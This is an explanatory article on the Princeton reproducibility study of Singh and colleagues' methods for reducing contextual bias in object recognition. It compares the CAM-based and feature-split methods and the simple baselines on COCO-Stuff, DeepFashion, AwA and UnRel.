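# The Princeton reproducibility study of contextual bias in object recognition

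## Contextual bias and how it was measured

Contextual bias is an image classifier's reliance on the things that usually appear with an object, which causes it to miss the object when they are absent. Skis are the standard example. The training images of COCO-Stuff, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs, include 2,180 that show skis with a person and 29 that show skis without one. A classifier can get nearly all of these right by treating the person as part of the evidence for skis, but it then has little evidence for recognising skis without a person, such as a pair leaning against a wall.

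Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, measured contextual bias and proposed two training methods to reduce it. The six authors worked at the University of California, Davis, Facebook AI and the University of Texas at Austin, and presented the paper at CVPR, a leading computer vision conference. Their code was still not public in October 2020, so Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context* rebuilt everything from the published text and emails with the original authors. Sunnie S. Y. Kim, Sharon Zhang, Nicole Meister and Olga Russakovsky wrote the report at Princeton University.

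The Princeton team wrote its report for the ML Reproducibility Challenge 2020, in which researchers re-tested papers from machine learning conferences and submitted their results for peer review. Reviewers accepted 23 reports for ReScience C, a journal for replications, which also published the accompanying editorial, *ML Reproducibility Challenge 2020* (Sinha, Dodge and colleagues, 2021).

The ski count above is a corrected figure. Singh and colleagues reported 2,209 images of skis with a person and 29 without, but Kim and colleagues found 2,180 and 29. These add up to 2,209, so the original figure was apparently the total for skis. Singh and colleagues confirmed the new count. The correction doesn't affect the argument, since the imbalance is enormous either way.

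### Bias, useful context and rare classes

Context often helps recognition. A grey blob beside a keyboard is probably a mouse, and people use such cues too, especially when part of an object is hidden. Singh and colleagues therefore wanted to improve recognition of objects outside their usual context without making it worse within that context. They did not try to remove context from the classifier, as other researchers had done with nuisance factors such as gender when predicting age. They described two kinds of error: missing a microwave that is outdoors, and reporting a refrigerator that isn't there because a microwave is in view. Their tests focus on the first.

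Contextual bias also differs from class imbalance, which is a shortage of images of some category. COCO-Stuff has no great shortage of images of skis, but few of them show skis without a person. One could treat that combination as a rare class and give it more weight in training. Singh and colleagues included corrections of that sort among their comparisons, though they expected them to fall short.

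### The bias ratio

To find the categories that suffer most, the original paper uses a ratio. Take a category b, such as skis, and another category z that often appears with it. Then:

bias(b, z) = (average predicted probability of b in images with both b and z) ÷ (average predicted probability of b in images with b but without z)

Every image in the calculation contains b. A ratio of 1 means that the classifier's average confidence in b is the same with and without z, and a ratio of 2 means that it halves when z is missing. For each b, the z with the highest ratio becomes its context category c, provided that c appears in at least 10 or 20 per cent of b's images, depending on the dataset. The 20 pairs with the highest ratios are the biased pairs used for testing in both papers.

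The ratio depends on the order of the two categories. For skis and person, it measures confidence in skis. If the order were reversed, it would measure confidence in "person" across photographs of people with and without skis, and there is no reason to expect the same value, since most people in photographs are not skiing.

Computing the ratio also requires a trained model, whereas the more common measure of this kind of bias only counts how often two labels occur together. Anyone with the dataset will find that 98.7 per cent of the ski images contain a person, but the ratio depends on what one particular classifier learned. The two measures can disagree badly. Toasters appear with a ceiling in 60 training images and without one in 91, so the counts give little sign of bias, yet Singh and colleagues computed a ratio of 3.70 for that pair, compared with 2.28 for skis and person. In 17 of their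 20 pairs from the clothing dataset DeepFashion, training images without the context outnumber those with it.

I would not read a high ratio as proof of reliance on context, however.

The images without c may simply be harder to classify. Singh and colleagues noticed that skateboards without a rider appear from more varied viewpoints, which would lower a classifier's confidence even if it ignored riders.

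The ratio is also unstable when its denominator is close to zero. Suppose a classifier gives a category an average probability of 0.90 with its context and 0.45 without it, for a ratio of 2. If a second training run lowers the 0.45 by 0.007, the ratio rises only to 2.03. But if the average without context is 0.010, the ratio starts at 90, and the same drop, to 0.003, raises it to 300.

For baseball glove and person, Singh and colleagues reported a ratio of 339, while Kim and colleagues got 31. No probability exceeds 1, so the average confidence in gloves without a person must have been below 0.003 in the first classifier and below about 0.032 in the second. A difference of at most about 0.03 in average confidence therefore produced ratios that differed by a factor of eleven. These averages also rest on very few images. Only 19 training images show a glove without a person, and both teams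 computed the ratio on a held-out fifth of the training set, which would contain about four of them. The pair still ranked first on both lists, so in this case the instability changed the ratio without affecting the rank.

### Four datasets and their biased pairs

| Dataset | Labels | Training images | Test images | Biased categories matched |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO-Stuff | 171 objects and background materials | 82,783 | 40,504 | 18 of 20 |
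| DeepFashion | 250 clothing attributes | 209,222 | 40,000 | 10 of 20 |
| Animals with Attributes (AwA) | 85 animal attributes | 30,337 | 6,985 | 18 of 20 |
| UnRel | objects in unusual settings | none | 1,071 | not applicable |

The argument relies mostly on COCO-Stuff. Its labels cover objects such as skis and background materials such as snow, but only the 80 object categories could count as biased. With AwA, a classifier learns attributes such as "blue" or "spots" from 40 kinds of animal and is tested on ten others. UnRel is used only to stress-test models trained on COCO-Stuff, and only three of its categories (car, bus and skateboard) are among the 20 biased ones.

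The last column of the table shows how many of the original paper's biased categories Kim and colleagues also found when they ran the selection with their own classifier. On COCO-Stuff they found 18 of the 20, with fork and mouse in place of microwave and tennis racket. Tennis racket had a ratio of 4.15 in the original paper and 1.26 in the report. Five of the 18 shared categories had a different context, so the match is looser than the count suggests. For skis, one of those five, the strongest context with the report's classifier was snow, at 2.22, just ahead of person, at 2.21.

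The two teams' lists of pairs matched least on DeepFashion, where the original authors had also cleaned their list by hand. AwA labels each kind of animal rather than each photograph, so many images share identical labels and several contexts can tie for the highest ratio. When they did, Kim and colleagues listed the original paper's choice where they could. Both teams also had to choose the AwA pairs using the test images, because the training animals have a different mix of attributes. The same photographs were therefore used to choose the pairs and to score the models.

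### Two test sets and two scores

For every biased pair (b, c), the test images fall into three groups: exclusive images contain b without c, co-occurring images contain both, and the rest do not contain b. The exclusive test set combines the first and third groups, and the co-occur test set combines the second and third. For skis (b) and person (c), there are 9 exclusive images, 984 co-occurring images and 39,511 images without skis. The exclusive test set has 39,520 images, of which 9 show skis, and the co-occur test set has 40,495, of which 984 do.

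The test needs images without skis because the score depends on how well the classifier ranks images with skis above those without. On COCO-Stuff, AwA and UnRel, both papers use mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100. The classifier ranks all images by its confidence that they show skis. For each image that does show skis, one calculates the percentage of images with skis among all those ranked up to and including it. The average of these percentages is the average precision for skis, which is 100 if all nine ski images top the list and 5 if only every twentieth image in the list shows skis. The mAP is the mean of the average precisions for all categories.

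Using the standard model, an ordinary classifier with no correction for contextual bias, Kim and colleagues measured an average precision for skis of 5.4 on the exclusive test set and 90.6 on the co-occur test set. Part of this gap arises because the exclusive images are so rare. A classifier that ignored people completely, but wrongly ranked 100 images without skis above every image with them, would have an average precision of about 76 if there were 984 ski images to find and about 5 if there were nine. The size of the gap is therefore not a measure of contextual bias alone. Comparing two models on the same test set avoids this problem.

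DeepFashion is scored by top-3 recall. For each attribute, this is the share of images with that attribute for which the classifier ranks it among its top three, and these shares are then averaged over attributes. Images without the attribute are not counted, so rarity cannot lower the score in the same way. In the original paper, the standard model still scored far lower without the context (4.9) than with it (17.8), and I find this clearer evidence of a real effect.

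### The standard model in both papers

Both teams started from ResNet-50, a widely used image recognition network already trained on the ImageNet collection, and trained it further on each dataset.

| Dataset and score | Test set | Original paper | Report, original's pairs | Report, own pairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| COCO-Stuff, mAP | exclusive | 24.5 | 23.9 | 20.6 |
| COCO-Stuff, mAP | co-occur | 66.2 | 65.0 | 63.7 |
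| DeepFashion, top-3 recall | exclusive | 4.9 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| DeepFashion, top-3 recall | co-occur | 17.8 | 22.8 | 18.4 |
| AwA, mAP | exclusive | 19.4 | 19.5 | 21.7 |
| AwA, mAP | co-occur | 72.2 | 69.0 | 69.9 |

On the original paper's category pairs, the COCO-Stuff scores agree to within about a point. The gap was larger on the 60 object categories outside the biased list, where the report's model scored 72.3 and the original scored 75.4. The DeepFashion scores are higher than the original's partly because Kim and colleagues found better training settings; with the published settings, they got 5.6 and 19.2. They concluded that the standard model was reproducible within a reasonable margin of error, which seems fair.

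The drop from 23.9 to 20.6 on Kim and colleagues' own COCO-Stuff pairs is more awkward, because the classifier is the same and only the list changed. They suspected that the different pairs caused the drop, and their per-category scores support this. Tennis racket and microwave, which are not on the new list, were among the easier exclusive categories, at 55.1 and 41.0, and together contributed 4.8 of the 23.9 points. Replacing a few categories can easily shift an average over 20, so a score for "the 20 most biased categories" means little without the list.

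From then on, the team trained and tested all their models on the original paper's pairs. This made their results comparable with the published ones, and it meant that the later comparisons tested only the methods, not the selection of pairs.

### Contextual bias in current models

Contextual bias persists in newer models that combine vision with language, though they learn from vastly more data than ResNet-50 did. Li, Ling and colleagues (2025), in *ORIC*, took 50 yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture and changed the object in each, keeping the pictures and correct answers the same. Where the answer was yes, they asked about something in the picture that fits the scene less well. Where it was no, they asked about something absent that would fit the scene better than the original object. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 fell from 100 to about 61 on macro F1, where guessing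 scores roughly 50. It missed a train in an office and reported a ball that was not there on a baseball field. On the full benchmark of 2,000 questions it scored 78.6, and the much smaller open model Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79.6. These questions are hard by design, since for objects that are present, the team kept those that GPT-5 had guessed were absent when it judged from a list of the other things in the scene. Small objects account for some of the errors but not all, since GPT-5's recall on large objects was also ten points lower than on an ordinary benchmark.

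In *Stranger Things*, Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026) returned to co-occurrence counts to sort images into typical and atypical combinations of objects, and found gaps of 5.4 to 11.0 points between the two on real photographs. The gap was 9.5 points for CLIP, trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions, and 11.0 for OpenCLIP, trained on about two billion. More data did not narrow the gap in that comparison, although larger detection models did have smaller gaps. On synthetic scenes, LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images in words, had smaller gaps than CLIP. Gairola and colleagues also checked whether objects in their synthetic scenes were simply hard to recognize. When an object was shown among things it never appears with in the training data, rather than alone, people's recall fell by 1 point and a recent image classifier's fell by 31. Neither study tested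 the strongest models of late 2026.

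## Two methods for reducing contextual bias, and what rebuilding them revealed

Both methods train the standard model further. The first stage produces that model by training ResNet-50 in the ordinary way, which on COCO-Stuff takes 100 passes through the training images. The loss is binary cross-entropy, which treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question and grows as the predicted probability moves away from the right answer. The second stage, which lasted 20 passes in the rebuilt version, continues training with a loss modified for the 20 biased pairs. Kim and colleagues also trained the standard model for 20 more passes with the unmodified loss and saw no improvement, so extra training alone does not explain the gains.

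The labels list what is in a photograph but not where it is. The CAM-based method uses the network itself to estimate locations, while the feature-split method does not use them.

### Class activation maps

A class activation map (CAM) is a heat map of the image regions a classifier uses to recognise a given category. *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) showed how to compute one from a network trained with only image labels.

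Near its end, ResNet-50 reduces a photograph to 2,048 small grids of numbers. Each grid records how strongly one learned feature responds at each position. The network averages each grid into a single number and computes the score for a category r as a weighted sum:

score(r) = Σ_k w_k(r) · F_k

Here F_k is the average response of feature k, and w_k(r) is the weight that the network has learned for that feature when scoring r. To make the map for an image I, one applies the same weights before averaging:

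CAM(I, r) at position (x, y) = Σ_k w_k(r) · f_k(x, y)

where f_k(x, y) is the response of feature k at that position. Averaging the map over all positions gives back the score, apart from a constant, so the map divides the score by location. If the skier is bright in the map for skis, the classifier is using the skier as evidence. The division is only approximate, since each position in the grid also responds to the area around it.

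### The overlap loss

Singh and colleagues reasoned that a classifier that relies less on the pixels of the context c should recognise b better when c is absent. For training images that contain both, their method therefore penalises overlap between the two maps:

L_O = Σ CAM(I, b) ⊙ CAM(I, c)

The sum is over the images I with both categories, and ⊙ multiplies the maps position by position. The product is large where both maps are high, so reducing it makes the maps overlap less.

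On its own, this loss has a useless solution: the maps can separate by drifting away from both objects. A regularisation term therefore keeps them close to CAM_pre, the maps of the standard model:

L_R = Σ ( |CAM_pre(I, b) − CAM(I, b)| + |CAM_pre(I, c) − CAM(I, c)| )

The combined loss is

L_CAM = λ1 · L_O + λ2 · L_R + L_BCE

where L_BCE is the ordinary binary cross-entropy and λ1 and λ2 set the strength of the other terms. The published values are 0.1 and 0.01.

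This design is somewhat at odds with its goal, because CAM_pre comes from the model whose bias the method is meant to correct. If the standard model's map for skis covers the skier, L_R pulls the new map back toward the skier.

Singh and colleagues themselves raised another concern, that pixels around the context can carry useful information about the object, which a method that discourages overlap may lose. They also doubted that the method would work when one thing covers another, as with a person and a shirt. Their category scores fit these concerns fairly well. On the co-occur test set, the largest losses were for spoon with bowl (6.8 points), cup with dining table (5.1) and potted plant with vase (3.2), all objects that tend to sit in or on their context. The same three lost the most in the rebuilt version, by 2.3 to 2.5 points each. But potted plants lost even more under the feature-split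 method, so overlap can't fully explain their losses.

### A tenfold change to a published setting

With the published weights, Kim and colleagues got weak results and maps that had drifted far from the objects. They then tried values of λ2 from 0.01 to 5, tuning on held-out training images, and settled on 0.1. These are the COCO-Stuff test scores:

| Model | Exclusive mAP | Co-occur mAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
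| Standard | 23.9 | 65.0 |
| CAM-based, λ2 = 0 | 24.4 | 64.6 |
| CAM-based, λ2 = 0.01 (published) | 24.6 | 64.6 |
| CAM-based, λ2 = 0.1 | 26.9 | 64.2 |

The original paper reported a gain of 1.9 points on exclusive images, from 24.5 to 26.4. The rebuilt method gained 0.7 points at the published setting and matched the original result only after a tenfold change to that setting, when it gained 3.0. Much stronger regularisation made the method less effective, as expected if regularisation ties the new maps to biased ones.

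The factor of ten could be explained by a difference in how the two teams scaled their maps, which the formulas don't specify. L_O multiplies two maps, whereas L_R subtracts one from another. If all map values are ten times smaller, L_O shrinks a hundredfold and L_R tenfold, so the same λ1 and λ2 give the regularisation term L_R ten times as much weight relative to L_O. Neither team tested this explanation.

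A later comparison from the same Princeton lab suggests an effect in the same direction, but smaller. In *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing*, Liang, Tureci and colleagues (2026) retrained both methods on the same 20 categories. On exclusive images, the CAM-based method scored 25.1, with a spread of 0.2, and the standard model scored 24.1, with a spread of 0.1.

### Splitting the features

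The feature-split method works on the 2,048 averages that the network computes just before its scores. Call this list x, and let W be the table of learned weights, with one row per feature and one column per category. The scores for all categories are then ŷ = Wᵀx. The method divides the features into two halves of 1,024, x_o and x_s, and divides the rows of W to match:

ŷ = W_oᵀ x_o + W_sᵀ x_s

So far this is the same sum written in two parts. But when a training image shows b without c, such as skis leaning against a wall, training leaves W_s unchanged and replaces x_s with its average over the last ten batches of images. Because this average does not depend on what the photograph shows, the network can improve its answer for the skis only through x_o and W_o. Singh and colleagues chose a running average because it made training more stable and stayed close to the values x_s takes at test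 time.

When skis appear with a person, both halves learn as usual, so the classifier can still use the person as evidence. This is the main difference from the CAM-based method, which penalises the use of context in those images. For skis, the CAM-based method changes how the network learns from 2,180 images with a person, while the feature-split method changes how it learns from the 29 without one.

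At test time the network uses all 2,048 features for every image. It has no label for whether a person is present, and it doesn't need one because it has the same structure as the standard model. It also takes no longer to run.

The method does not directly prevent x_o from encoding people. Images of skis with a person also train x_o, and they vastly outnumber the exclusive images, which show skis without a person. The weight given to the exclusive images matters because the method relies on them to counteract this imbalance.

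Singh and colleagues described splitting the features at random. Kim and colleagues instead split the feature list in the middle, which gave better results on COCO-Stuff and DeepFashion but worse results on AwA. The order of the features should have no meaning, so a middle split is effectively another random split. The differences may just reflect variation between training runs.

### The weight on exclusive images

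The original paper gives exclusive images a larger weight α in the loss:

α = √( number of training images with b and c ÷ number with b but without c )

when b appears without c, and α = 1 otherwise. The loss for each category is then

−α · [ t · log σ(ŷ) + (1 − t) · log(1 − σ(ŷ)) ]

where t is 1 if the category is present and 0 if it is not, and σ converts a score into a probability.

For skis, α is √(2,180 ÷ 29), or about 8.7. The 29 exclusive images then count as much as 251 ordinary ones, and the imbalance falls from 75:1 to about 8.7:1. Without the square root, the two groups would have equal weight.

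Singh and colleagues also set a minimum for α, which was 3 on COCO-Stuff and AwA and 5 on DeepFashion. Kim and colleagues found that this minimum, rather than the formula, set α for most pairs, because the formula gave a lower value for 13 of the 20 pairs on COCO-Stuff, 19 of 20 on AwA and all 20 on DeepFashion. Apples, clocks, potted plants, toasters and hair driers appear more often without their context than with it, so the formula alone would have reduced the weight of their exclusive images. Kim and colleagues describe α in their prose as a plain ratio, but their three counts match the training images only if α is the square root of that ratio.

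Seven COCO-Stuff categories have weights above the minimum, ranging from 3.3 to 9.9. They are handbag, sports ball, snowboard, skateboard, skis, baseball glove and tennis racket, and all have "person" as their context. Handbag's score did not change, but the other six account for the rebuilt feature-split method's entire net gain on exclusive images. They gained a combined 92 points of average precision, while the remaining 14 categories lost about 9. The original paper's scores show much the same pattern. The gain is large where the imbalance is extreme, but the six categories have only 118 exclusive test images in total.

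### Splitting and weighting together

To find out which part of the method does the work, Kim and colleagues trained models with only the split or only the weighting:

| Model | Exclusive mAP | Co-occur mAP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 23.9 | 65.0 |
| Split without weighting | 23.6 | 65.4 |
| Weighting without split | 24.0 | 64.8 |
| Split and weighting | 28.1 | 64.8 |

If the two effects were additive, the full method would score 23.7 on exclusive images. It scores 28.1, so nearly all of the gain depends on combining both parts. Kim and colleagues emphasised that splitting alone did worse than the standard model, but I put little weight on that difference of 0.3, because Liang and colleagues give a spread of 0.5 for the feature-split method's exclusive score. I would treat the first three models in the table as equal.

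Splitting alone would fail for a fairly clear reason. The 29 exclusive ski images can change only W_o and the features in x_o, but the 2,180 others also train these and dominate their training. Weighting gives the exclusive images more influence.

The failure of weighting alone is harder to explain. It may have failed because weights affect deep networks early in training but matter less and less once the network can separate its training examples, as *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) found. A weight multiplies the loss, so it has little effect once the loss is close to zero. Splitting might help by making the exclusive images harder to fit, since half of the features no longer describe them. Their loss would then stay higher for longer, and so the weight would continue to matter.

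This can't be the full explanation, because one of the simple baselines gives exclusive images ten times the weight without any split, and it reached 28.5. For skis, skateboards, gloves and rackets, α is already between 8 and 10, so it is odd that α alone did so little. The thirteen categories at the minimum differ more, with a weight of 3 instead of 10, but raising the minimum in the full method brought no meaningful improvement. We can't tell where the model that used α alone fell short without its category scores. The experiment shows only that this particular weighting needed the split, not that weighting in general does.

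### How many features to reserve

The choice of 1,024 features for x_o looks arbitrary, given how few exclusive images there are to learn from. Kim and colleagues tried seven sizes. Each pair below gives the exclusive score and then the co-occur score, while UnRel has a single score.

| Features in x_o | COCO-Stuff, mAP | UnRel, mAP | AwA, mAP | DeepFashion, top-3 recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
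| Standard model | 23.9 / 65.0 | 43.0 | 19.5 / 69.0 | 7.0 / 22.8 |
| 256 | 23.8 / 65.9 | 47.8 | 18.5 / 69.7 | 3.2 / 12.5 |
| 512 | 26.7 / 65.9 | 50.1 | 18.7 / 69.0 | 3.4 / 12.9 |
| 768 | 27.2 / 65.8 | 50.4 | 19.1 / 69.2 | 4.6 / 14.3 |
| 1,024 | 28.1 / 64.8 | 49.9 | 19.2 / 68.6 | 12.2 / 27.1 |
| 1,280 | 24.8 / 66.0 | 45.8 | 19.3 / 69.9 | 4.0 / 13.7 |
| 1,536 | 23.0 / 66.1 | 44.2 | 19.5 / 70.3 | 2.7 / 13.9 |
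| 1,792 | 21.7 / 66.2 | 40.6 | 19.7 / 70.8 | 2.3 / 14.1 |

There is no general trend. An even split was best for exclusive images on COCO-Stuff, while 768 features did slightly better on UnRel. On AwA, the exclusive score rose with every increase in size.

In the DeepFashion column, recall on exclusive images jumps from 4.6 to 12.2 at 1,024 features and falls back to 4.0 at the next size. All sizes except 1,024 do worse than the standard model. A gradual change in the size of x_o should not produce such a spike. The spike looks more like the result of a difference in training settings between the runs, although the report mentions none.

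On AwA, the rebuilt feature-split method failed to beat the standard model at the original size. With 1,792 features it did, scoring 19.7 and 70.8 against 19.5 and 69.0. This is only weak evidence for the method, because the exclusive gain is 0.2 points and 1,792 is the best of seven sizes as judged by the test scores. Trying several settings and keeping the best will usually produce some improvement by chance. The AwA test images had also been used already to choose the biased pairs. A fairer test would choose the size using some of the 40 training animals, then score it once on the ten test animals.

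### Changing the training images instead

More recent work has tried to supply the missing examples. Liang and colleagues adapted an image generator to individual training photographs, used it to produce versions without the usual context, and discarded those in which another model still detected that context. With 96,000 generated images added to the training set, a ResNet-50 scored 29.5 on exclusive images and 66.4 on co-occurring ones, compared with 26.8 and 64.1 for the feature-split method and 24.1 and 64.8 for the standard model.

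Gairola and colleagues used a technique that needed fewer resources, pasting objects into training photographs alongside things they rarely appear with. This reduced the gap between typical and atypical combinations by up to 1.6 points on real photographs and up to 23 points on synthetic scenes.

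## Which claims held up and which did not

Singh and colleagues claimed that both methods recognise biased categories better outside their usual context, with little loss inside it. They also claimed that the methods train about as fast as an ordinary classifier and beat simpler corrections. Kim and colleagues tested these claims on the original paper's category pairs. Each table cell gives the standard model's score, then the method's. The DeepFashion scores are top-3 recall and the rest are mAP.

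| Method, dataset and test set | Original paper | Report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CAM-based, COCO-Stuff, exclusive | 24.5 → 26.4 | 23.9 → 26.9 |
| CAM-based, COCO-Stuff, co-occur | 66.2 → 64.9 | 65.0 → 64.2 |
| CAM-based, UnRel | 42.0 → 45.3 | 43.0 → 46.8 |
| Feature-split, COCO-Stuff, exclusive | 24.5 → 28.8 | 23.9 → 28.1 |
| Feature-split, COCO-Stuff, co-occur | 66.2 → 66.0 | 65.0 → 64.8 |
| Feature-split, DeepFashion, exclusive | 4.9 → 9.2 | 7.0 → 12.2 |
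| Feature-split, DeepFashion, co-occur | 17.8 → 20.1 | 22.8 → 27.1 |
| Feature-split, AwA, exclusive | 19.4 → 20.8 | 19.5 → 19.2 |
| Feature-split, AwA, co-occur | 72.2 → 72.8 | 69.0 → 68.6 |
| Feature-split, UnRel | 42.0 → 52.1 | 43.0 → 49.9 |

### Gains outside the usual context

The report's separately written implementation closely matched the original paper's results for the feature-split method on COCO-Stuff. The method gained 4.2 points on exclusive images, compared with 4.3 in the original, and lost 0.2 points on co-occurring images in both. The CAM-based method also gained in both, though the rebuilt version needed much stronger regularisation to do so. When Liang and colleagues retrained the two methods, the gains were smaller but still several times the spreads they reported.

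Kim and colleagues wrote that they had reproduced the CAM-based results to within 0.5 points of mAP. The exclusive score on COCO-Stuff was within that margin, at 26.9 against the original 26.4, but the co-occur scores differed by 0.7 and the UnRel scores by 1.5.

Neither method reduced scores much on the 60 object categories outside the biased list. In the original paper, both lowered the score by 0.2 points from 75.4. In the report, the score started at 72.3, and the CAM-based method lowered it by 0.1 points and feature-split by 0.2.

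On DeepFashion, the rebuilt feature-split method gained somewhat more than the original did, and its recall on exclusive images rose for 18 of the 20 attributes. The CAM-based method has no DeepFashion or AwA scores because many attributes have no clear location in a photograph.

### No gain on AwA

The original improvement from feature-split did not reappear on AwA, where the rebuilt method scored 0.3 points below the standard model on exclusive images and 0.4 below on co-occurring ones. Neither paper reports repeated training runs, and drops this small are within the spread that Liang and colleagues found for feature-split's exclusive score on COCO-Stuff, so they can't show that the method harms performance.

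That 1.4-point improvement depended on two of the 20 attributes. In the original paper, the score for "tree" rose by 18.5 points and the score for "longleg" by 10.6, while the other 18 attributes together lost about one point. In the reproducibility report, both scores fell.

There are 874 exclusive test images for "tree" and 720 for "longleg", and the same two counts recur for several other attributes. This suggests that each set shows only one kind of animal. If so, the entire original gain came from how one classifier ranked two kinds of animal.

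### Training time

Singh and colleagues wrote that training with either method takes nearly the same time as training a standard classifier. This was about right for feature-split on COCO-Stuff, where a pass through the training images took Kim and colleagues 13.3 minutes, compared with 12.9 for the standard model. The difference was larger on DeepFashion, at 20.9 minutes compared with 16.8.

The CAM-based method took 17.3 minutes per pass on COCO-Stuff, a third longer than the standard model. According to the report's appendix, it also needed two graphics cards, although the main text describes one card and smaller batches. Kim and colleagues suspected that the two teams had implemented the method differently. The delay matters little because only the last 20 passes use the modified loss, which adds about an hour and a half to a training run of at least 35 hours.

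### The simple baselines

The claim to beat simpler corrections is the one that the reproduction weakened most. Both papers compared the two methods with these baselines:

- Label deletion removes the label c from training images that contain both b and c.
- Image deletion removes those images altogether. On COCO-Stuff this leaves 53,451 of the 82,783 training images.
- Tenfold weighting multiplies the loss for b by ten when b appears without c.
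- Negative penalty multiplies the loss for c by ten in the same images, to discourage the classifier from reporting a context that isn't there.
- Split categories replace b with two categories, "b with c" and "b without c".
- Class balancing gives more weight to whichever of the exclusive, co-occurring and other groups has fewer images.
- Attribute decorrelation, a method from 2014 that both teams used only on AwA, discourages classifiers for different attributes from relying on the same features.

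Each cell below gives the exclusive score and then the co-occur score.

| Method | COCO-Stuff, original | COCO-Stuff, report | DeepFashion, report | AwA, report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label deletion | 25.2 / 65.9 | 24.5 / 64.6 | 7.5 / 24.4 | 18.9 / 63.2 |
| Image deletion | 28.4 / 28.7 | 29.0 / 59.6 | 5.6 / 13.0 | 21.7 / 65.2 |
| Tenfold weighting | 30.4 / 60.8 | 28.5 / 60.0 | 29.5 / 43.6 | 20.0 / 67.7 |
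| Negative penalty | 23.8 / 66.1 | 23.9 / 64.7 | 7.8 / 23.8 | 19.6 / 69.0 |
| Split categories | 19.1 / 64.3 | 25.4 / 64.7 | 4.9 / 11.1 | 18.2 / 64.2 |
| Class balancing | 25.0 / 66.1 | 24.6 / 64.7 | 8.0 / 24.8 | 19.9 / 68.2 |
| Attribute decorrelation | – | – | – | 20.6 / 69.8 |
| Feature-split, for comparison | 28.8 / 66.0 | 28.1 / 64.8 | 12.2 / 27.1 | 19.2 / 68.6 |

Tenfold weighting already had the best exclusive score on COCO-Stuff in the original paper. Singh and colleagues argued for feature-split because it came close to that score without sacrificing performance on co-occurring images. Their argument held up on COCO-Stuff in the reproducibility report, where image deletion and tenfold weighting each lost at least five points on co-occurring images.

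Image deletion is a much stronger alternative than the original paper suggested. Its co-occur score was 28.7 in that paper, which would rule it out for most purposes, but 59.6 in the report. Liang and colleagues got 60.1. The original paper and the report may have used different starting networks for this baseline, but the original paper doesn't specify its own. Kim and colleagues applied the deletion to the standard model, which had already learned from the co-occurring images over 100 passes. A network not trained on those images would have had at most 29 photographs from which to learn about skis.

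The choice between image deletion and feature-split then depends on how much unusual contexts matter. In the report, image deletion scored 0.9 points higher than feature-split on exclusive images and 5.2 points lower on co-occurring ones, so the exclusive score would have to count almost six times as much as the co-occurring score for image deletion to be preferable. Liang and colleagues reported exclusive scores of 28.1 for image deletion and 26.8 for feature-split, and with their results the exclusive score would only have to count three times as much.

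Class balancing had little effect in either paper, perhaps because the reweighting was so mild. It weights each image in a group of n by (1 − β) ÷ (1 − βⁿ), and Singh and colleagues set β to 0.99. At that setting, an exclusive ski image counts about four times as much as a co-occurring one, but for a category with several hundred exclusive images, the two weights are almost equal.

The more serious challenge comes from DeepFashion. Singh and colleagues gave no score for tenfold weighting there, and wrote that the baselines showed the same trends on the other datasets as on COCO-Stuff. But Kim and colleagues found that tenfold weighting raised recall from 7.0 to 29.5 on exclusive images and from 22.8 to 43.6 on co-occurring ones, the best results on both test sets by a wide margin.

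Tenfold weighting also lowered recall on the other attributes. Over all 250 attributes, its recall was 23.3, while the other methods ranged from 23.8 to 24.3. The overall figure includes the 20 biased attributes, which gained more than 20 points on average, so by a rough calculation the remaining 230 must have lost two to three points on average. Top-3 recall allows only three attributes per image, and the extra weight probably pushed the biased attributes into those places, displacing others.

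Some of feature-split's own gain on DeepFashion may come from the same effect, since the method gives the exclusive images of all 20 attributes a weight of 5. Kim and colleagues tested this weighting without the split only on COCO-Stuff, so how much the split contributes on DeepFashion is unknown.

The original paper highlights that feature-split outperforms attribute decorrelation on AwA, by 20.8 to 18.4 on exclusive images. In the reproduction, feature-split scored 19.2 and attribute decorrelation 20.6. This is weak evidence against feature-split, because Kim and colleagues had neither code nor published settings for attribute decorrelation and may have built a better version of it.

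Image deletion had the best exclusive score on AwA in both papers, even though it probably left only about a twentieth of the images to train on. Kim and colleagues reported that a training pass took 0.5 minutes with deletion instead of 8.8. AwA is a poor guide to which method is best if removing that much data gives the top score.

### Which categories improved

On COCO-Stuff, feature-split's entire net gain across the 20 categories comes from the six kinds of sports equipment paired with "person". The averages below are calculated from both teams' per-category exclusive scores, and neither team published them. Each cell gives the original paper's average, then the report's.

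| Categories | Exclusive test images | Standard | CAM-based | Feature-split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six kinds of sports equipment | 118 | 16.3 / 15.3 | 20.1 / 21.4 | 31.0 / 30.7 |
| The other 14 | 7,145 | 28.0 / 27.6 | 29.0 / 29.3 | 27.8 / 27.0 |

Among the other 14 categories, feature-split did particularly badly on cups, which have 1,514 exclusive test images. Their score fell by 5.6 points in the original paper and by 6.3 in the report. The score for clocks fell by 4.1 and 5.8 points, respectively. These losses were measured on far more images than the gains were.

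The CAM-based method had smaller gains on the sports equipment but improved more categories. Exclusive scores rose in 18 of the 20 categories in the original paper and in 19 in the report, although a few of the increases were tiny. Someone more interested in cups and cars than in skis would have reason to prefer this method. However, the rebuilt version's broad gains come from one run at the stronger regularisation setting.

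The test set has only nine exclusive images of skis, so moving one from near the bottom of the ranking to the top raises average precision by at least 11 points. The rebuilt feature-split method gained 21.4 points on skis, which two such moves could produce. The original gain was similar, at 24.2 points, so the training method's effect on these photographs seems real. But both teams used the same nine photographs, so their agreement is weak evidence of how the method would do on others.

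Kim and colleagues also looked for exclusive images that feature-split recognised and the standard model missed. They found one of a skateboard, four of a snowboard and three of a microwave. Both models missed another 11, 4 and 131 images respectively. Average precision for skateboards had risen by 21 points, but this score can rise when images are ranked better, even if the classifier's confidence is still too low for it to report the object.

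Liang and colleagues also drew up a new list of biased categories, leaving out those with fewer than 30 images for evaluation, which removed most of the sports equipment. On the remaining 14 categories, feature-split scored 0.3 points below the standard model on exclusive images and 0.7 points below on co-occurring ones, but it improved the bias ratio in eight categories. The ratio can fall because confidence drops when the context is present, so a better ratio does not necessarily mean better recognition.

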